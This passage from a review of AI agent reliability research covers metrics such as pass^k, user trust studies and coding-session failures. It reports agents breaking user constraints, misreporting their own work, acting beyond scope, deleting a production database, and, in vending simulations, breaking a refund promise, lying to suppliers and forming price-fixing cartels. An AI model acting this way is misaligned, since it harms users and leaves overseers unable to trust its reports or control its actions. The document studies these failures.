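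To tell whether repetition predicts failure, we have to compare failed runs with successful ones, which may contain just as much of it. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of one group of fault-finding runs and 59% of the other, but the paper is unclear about which group succeeded. Incorrect verification, where the agent approves a wrong result, appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

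Suppose a quarter of all runs fail and the 71% figure is for failed runs. A run with step repetition would then have a 29% chance of having failed, barely above the 25% for any run. A run with incorrect verification would have a 61% chance. Under the other reading, repetition would be slightly more common in successful runs. A company that can review only some of its runs would do better to look for incorrect verification.

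The same paper suggests that some repetition may be a natural part of exploration. But it also reports that most repeated tool calls in its runs came from agents retrying failed calls without correcting them, and it found no evidence of productive re-analysis. These statements are consistent only if many agents wasted calls this way and still found the fault.

### Three possible explanations

**Hard tasks cause both repetition and failure.** The bugs that Claude Code failed to repair needed more varied and scattered edits than the ones it repaired, so its failed attempts would probably have taken more work even without unnecessary steps. An agent's own earlier work can also make a task harder. When Shen and colleagues replaced an agent's code with a correct version before a round, models could solve 57% of the rounds that had counted as failures when agents continued from their own code.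 That share is probably too high, because the scoring counts every round after the first failure as failed, even those the agent never attempted.

**Repetition causes failure by using up the available steps.** Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave models 20 steps to work out which parts of a mechanical puzzle unlock which others. Groups of trials with more loops had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.69). When the researchers falsified 40% of the action results reported to GPT-4o, an older model, loops became about 26% less common and the success rate rose from 23% to about 66%.

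This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed something while keeping the puzzle the same. But fewer loops cannot explain the whole gain. Even if every trial that no longer looped had gone from failure to success, the success rate would have risen by at most 26 percentage points, and it rose by 43. The false reports must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model try parts it would otherwise have ignored.

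Failed runs may contain more repetition even if the repetition does no harm, because an agent that solves its task usually ends the run, while one that fails may continue until it reaches a limit. Bai and colleagues compared 100 problems that all eight models failed with the problems that all eight solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the failed problems, but Kimi-K2 used about two million more. The researchers think this is probably because models have no reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task. Two other results fit this explanation. All 27 models in TAE-Bench averaged more calls in failed runs, and the smallest model trained with DeLoop stopped making most of its duplicate calls but solved hardly any more tasks.

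### An experiment to tell them apart

An evaluator can first use existing logs to compare runs of the same model on the same task. If task difficulty explains the association between repetition and failure, failed runs of a task should contain no more repetition than successful ones. If they do contain more, the evaluator can then count repetition in only the first ten calls of each run, excluding runs that ended before the tenth. If the difference disappears, that suggests failed runs repeat more only because they last longer.

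Logs cannot show whether repetition causes failure, because an early mistake can make the rest of a task harder and cause both. To test this, the evaluator needs to save the state of each run at its first duplicate call and continue from there in three randomly assigned versions. The first continues normally. In the second, duplicate calls do not count towards the step limit. In the third, the harness ends the run after three more duplicates and asks the agent for its best answer so far. Every version should keep the duplicates in the context, since removing them could make the agent repeat them.

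| Explanation | Same task, whole runs | Same task, first ten calls | Duplicates don't count towards the limit | Run ends after three more duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks cause both | No link with failure | No link | Success unchanged | Success unchanged, cost falls |
| Repetition uses up the budget | More repetition in failures | More repetition in failures | Success rises | Success may fall |
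| The agent cannot tell when to stop | More repetition in failures | No link | Success unchanged, cost rises | Success unchanged, cost falls |

More than one explanation may hold, and the answer could differ between models, so the evaluator should report each model separately. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 50% requires about 385 independent runs of each version. Claude Code's repairs cost an average of $2.01 each in Nashid and colleagues' study, so at that price the runs would cost about $775 per version.

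## Reliability and user trust in deployed agents

An agent that completes a task once may fail on the next attempt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as reproducible success across repeated executions. In deployment, a successful run must also stay within the user's limits, such as a budget, a deadline or a list of forbidden actions.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark with a strict measure of reliability. Agents attempt each of 507 business tasks 20 times, and a run succeeds only if it makes the required changes to the records and no incorrect extra ones. The airline run would pass because its five surplus calls changed nothing. A run that refunded booking A but also bought a new ticket would fail. Redundant calls therefore lower this kind of reliability only if they exceed a limit on time or money, or lead to a harmful action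 later.

### Four successes in four attempts

τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of four successes in four attempts is $0.8^4$, or 0.41. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success, which here is $1 - 0.2^4$, or 0.998. It suits a programmer who can test four attempts and keep one that works. A customer whose refund fails gets no benefit from the attempts that would have succeeded.

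If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials of a task, the unbiased estimate for that task is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Eight successes in ten trials give 70/210, or 0.33, for $k = 4$. Raising the observed 8/10 to the fourth power gives 0.41, but this method overestimates on average. Observed success rates vary around the true rate, and after taking the fourth power, the high ones raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. For a task with a true success rate of 80%, the method averages about 0.47 over many sets of ten trials, compared with the correct value of 0.41.

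The unbiased estimate is very coarse for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% from eight successes in ten trials and interprets it as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the true success rate is 80%, that chance is about 17%. With ten trials and $k = 8$, the formula can only return 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so its results need to be averaged over many tasks.

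An average success rate doesn't determine pass^k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that repeated runs are not independent when they share conditions such as task difficulty or a prompt template. For example, one agent might have an 80% chance of completing any task on each run, while another always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest. Both average 80%, but their pass^4 scores, the share of tasks completed in all four runs, are 41% and 80%. The second agent is easier to deploy because a company can find out which requests it cannot handle and send them to people. Distinguishing the two agents requires several runs per task, yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that researchers too often report a success rate from a single run.

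### Consistency in 15 models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench airline tasks. They scored how consistent the agents were, how well they coped with changed conditions, whether their confidence matched their results, and how often and how badly they broke constraints. For each task with an observed success rate $\hat{p}$, outcome consistency is

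$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2.$$

An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Success rates of 80% and 20% both give 0.36, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. Using few trials also inflates the score. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.2 when each score is calculated from five runs.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5, were from mid-2026. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in repeated runs but in a different order, and their token use varied widely. A redundancy rate measured from one run per task may therefore differ in the next run. Most models handled deliberately introduced tool failures well, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording of the request.

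### One harmful error in a hundred steps

The usual argument that long runs are dangerous assumes that every step has the same independent probability $e$ of causing harm. The chance that a run of $n$ steps causes no harm is then $(1-e)^n$. If $e$ is 1%, that chance is 90% for ten steps and 82% for twenty, so every redundant call seems to add risk. The result changes a lot under different assumptions.

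| Assumption | 10 steps clean | 20 steps clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk at every step | 90% | 82% |
| 10% risk per step in a tenth of the runs, none in the others | 93% | 91% |
| 1% risk per step, but the agent repairs four errors in five | 98% | 96% |
| 1% risk only when the agent tries to change something, in three steps of every ten | 97% | 94% |

The second row has the same average risk as the first, but the risk is concentrated in a few difficult runs. The third row holds only if the agent notices the error before it does permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

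The last row resembles the airline run, where only calls 6, 7 and 10 tried to change anything. The reference solution has two such calls, so the five surplus calls added only one risky attempt. Looking up booking A twice may be harmless. A read can still cause trouble indirectly, for instance by filling the context until compaction removes an instruction. It can also prevent harm, as the policy check does. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs. The formula is a reasonable warning about scale, but a company should measure its own agent's failure rate at the lengths it plans to use.

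### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

Benchmarks measure how often agents fail, but not how those failures affect users. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 public repositories, dated September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat, a collection of logged command-line sessions. About three-fifths of the sessions took place in code editors and the rest on the command line.

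The researchers looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects or objects to the agent. They used GPT-5.4 in three stages:

1. The model read each session as a whole and recorded every breakdown, with quotations and turn numbers. This produced 29,896 records.
2. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each record, and kept 16,118 (53.9%). Over half of the rejected records relied on something the log didn't show. Most of the others criticised the agent for something the developer hadn't complained about.
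3. It labelled each remaining episode by form, cause, damage and resolution.

Two experts reviewed 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% to be genuine. They also rated how completely the method had covered 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2. On 100 labelled records, the model matched the experts' agreed labels 82% of the time on average, but only 64% for the severity of the damage.

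| Form | All episodes | Editor | Command line | Share over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% | Rising |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% | No consistent trend |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% | Rising |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% | Falling |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% | Falling |
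| Acted beyond the stated scope | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% | Falling |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% | No clear trend |

An episode can take more than one form, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Acting beyond the stated scope is the form closest to goal drift. In one example, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the presentation's proportions even though the developer wanted landscape. Constraint violations include drift, but also cases where the agent never followed the rule. No category covers redundant steps, and developers would rarely object to a repeated lookup they hadn't noticed.

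These percentages are shares of the episodes in which a developer objected, so they do not mean that 38% of sessions contained a constraint violation. Constraint violations made up a larger share of episodes on the command line than in editors, but episodes were less frequent there, at 0.051 per user turn against 0.132 in editors. Multiplying each share by its episode rate gives very roughly 2.5 constraint violations per 100 user turns on the command line and 4.3 in editors. Users often hand over more work in a command-line turn, so even this comparison doesn't show which setting is safer.

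Tang and colleagues also looked at consecutive sessions in the same repository. After a session with at least one episode, the next session also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. If the share of sessions with at least one episode stayed constant, these figures imply that it was about 41%.

The number of episodes per turn fell significantly between February 2025 and April 2026, while constraint violations and misreporting each made up a larger share of episodes. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean more violations per turn. For example, if episodes per turn halved while the share of constraint violations rose from 30% to 45%, there would still be a quarter fewer violations per turn. The share of constraint violations rose significantly both in editors and on the command line when each was analyzed separately. The share of misreporting did not rise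 significantly in either, so its overall rise may partly reflect the greater number of command-line sessions in later months.

### Effort, trust and lasting damage

According to the model's labels, the developer lost only effort and trust in 90.50% of episodes, while 8.44% caused easily reversed damage and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of the 11, an agent repeatedly changed a login system's settings and, according to the developer, destroyed user data.

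The 90.50% figure is less certain than it looks. If the sample of 100 records resembled the full set, the model gave about 90 of them the same severity label, but it matched the experts on only 64 of the 100. The experts must therefore have labeled at least 26 of those 90 differently. Most episodes still probably did no lasting damage, since hard-to-reverse damage was also below 2% in a second model's labels.

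Tang and colleagues found a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. These figures are weak evidence of how well agents correct themselves, because the data exclude mistakes that an agent fixes before anyone complains.

### Pushback in half of all turns

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) now contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In the September 2026 release, users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output after about 46% of prompts. They did one or the other in 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

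The 46% is about nine times the 0.051 episodes per turn that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, even though the two studies share some sessions. Much of the difference comes from their definitions. Baumann and colleagues count corrections, rejections and failure reports, and a correction can be the user supplying information missing from the request. Tang and colleagues kept only breakdowns that the quotations clearly supported. Neither figure is a failure rate. A language model rated 87.5% of the SWE-chat sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, so a session can end well despite frequent pushback.

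Users also interrupt agents deliberately to review their plans. In 14.7% of interruptions, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends planning, although that tool accounts for 0.1% of all calls. These users apparently read the plan and stopped the agent before it changed any code. In other cases the agent had gone off course. One user asked for an update to a README file, saw the agent running installation commands, and interrupted to repeat the request word for word.

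The sample leaves out some of the worst sessions because the logging tool doesn't record those that developers abandon without committing anything. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and scored zero, average success would fall from 73.2 to 58.6. The developers had also chosen to publish their logs, and about 16% of sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool.

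### Experiments on questions and delays

Rabanser and colleagues cite a global Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. To find out what makes people trust an agent less, researchers have to vary the agent's behaviour and measure how people's trust changes.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested clarifying questions with 180 participants. Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock and having it installed within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Of the assistant's three answers, one met every stated requirement and the other two each broke one.

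Participants who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an answer that broke a requirement when the assistant had asked about that part of the task. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the drop in checking.

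The researchers had picked questions that mattered to the decision, so these results do not show the effect of needless ones. In Han and colleagues' ride-booking study, people penalised an extra turn about twice as heavily as an extra tool call, but they were judging the efficiency of recorded runs, not their own trust.

Studies disagree about how response delays affect users. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for an assistant to begin its answer. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than did those who waited longer. Many participants took a pause as a sign of deliberation, though long waits sometimes led to frustration or doubts about reliability. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent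 Virtual Agents* (2025) found that delays reduced trust and willingness to continue. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), longer waits did not detectably improve users' opinion of the answers, and users were less likely to keep asking questions after a long wait.

Part of the disagreement could be due to the setting, since a pause may seem thoughtful when someone is waiting for written advice but awkward in a conversation. The longest wait in Tan and colleagues' study was 20 seconds, while an agent that makes fifty redundant calls can keep a user waiting for many minutes.

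### Repetition, unrequested actions and delegation

There is little evidence on repeated calls and unrequested actions, and none of these experiments varied either one. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites a study of 248 people using an agent for tasks such as booking flights, in which the quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement affected trust. That finding is relevant to drift, but a poor plan is different from an unrequested action. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) examines trust and regret among 20 students who used an agent that can send emails and run commands. A sample that small can show what worries people, but not precisely how much each fault matters.

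A simple, direct test would have participants watch the airline agent cancel and refund booking A in one of four randomly assigned versions: the five necessary calls alone, or those calls plus several repeated lookups, unrequested flight searches, or an unrequested ticket purchase that the agent then reverses. The researchers would ask participants how much they trust the agent, then measure their willingness to delegate by letting them choose whether it may handle a second booking without approval.

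Researchers usually infer trust in deployed agents from what users let the agents do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new Claude Code users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Anthropic interprets the rise as growing trust, but also notes, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that the product asks for approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users changing the setting to suit their preferences. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it, which would make the remaining experienced users more trusting on average.

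Users' willingness to let an agent do more does not show that their trust in it is justified. In SWE-chat sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, users kept 65.0% of its lines, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say the higher share could mean better output or less scrutiny. Commits from the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code also introduced about three times as many security flaws per line.

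### When nobody is watching

The developer provided much of the protection in these coding sessions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. They cite two incidents in which an agent violated the user's restrictions. Replit's assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

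Unattended runs are also harder to evaluate. Tang and colleagues' method depends on a developer objecting, so it would find no episodes in a run that nobody watched, however badly the agent behaved. The agent's own report is a poor substitute. In an experiment that Jarmak (2026) describes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, one model submitted work in every trial but solved the problem in only 44%.

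Andon Labs, an AI safety company, studies long unattended runs with Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent must deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay, reasoning that "every dollar matters".

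Newer models have not improved steadily in this respect. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, June 2026) reports that deceptive negotiation had largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.8 but returned with Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a competing offer. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes an August test in which three models ran competing machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, but this is a poor comparison with the earlier balances because the models were competing.

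These agents mostly kept pursuing profit throughout the simulated year, so they would probably score well on a test of goal drift. However, they failed to observe limits that an owner would expect them to respect without being told. An average bank balance doesn't show these failures or how much the five runs differed.

Real deployments can go wrong in less calculated ways. Futurism describes a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran the business and another acted as its chief executive. Starting with $1,000, they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Newer models have since done much better in simulations, but the setting is different, so those results don't show that a current agent would run the same kiosk safely.

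An operator can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do. In a database incident that Jarmak analyses, the same failure could affect both the main data and the recovery data. A separate backup would have removed that shared risk, which a warning in the prompt could not do. Similarly, the airline agent's payment system could require the customer's approval before any ticket is bought, however the agent interprets the task.

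Permissions cannot prevent every harmful action, since an agent allowed to cancel bookings can cancel the wrong one. A company has to estimate the remaining risk by testing. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 does harm, it needs about 3,000 independent test runs, all harmless, on tasks that resemble its real work.
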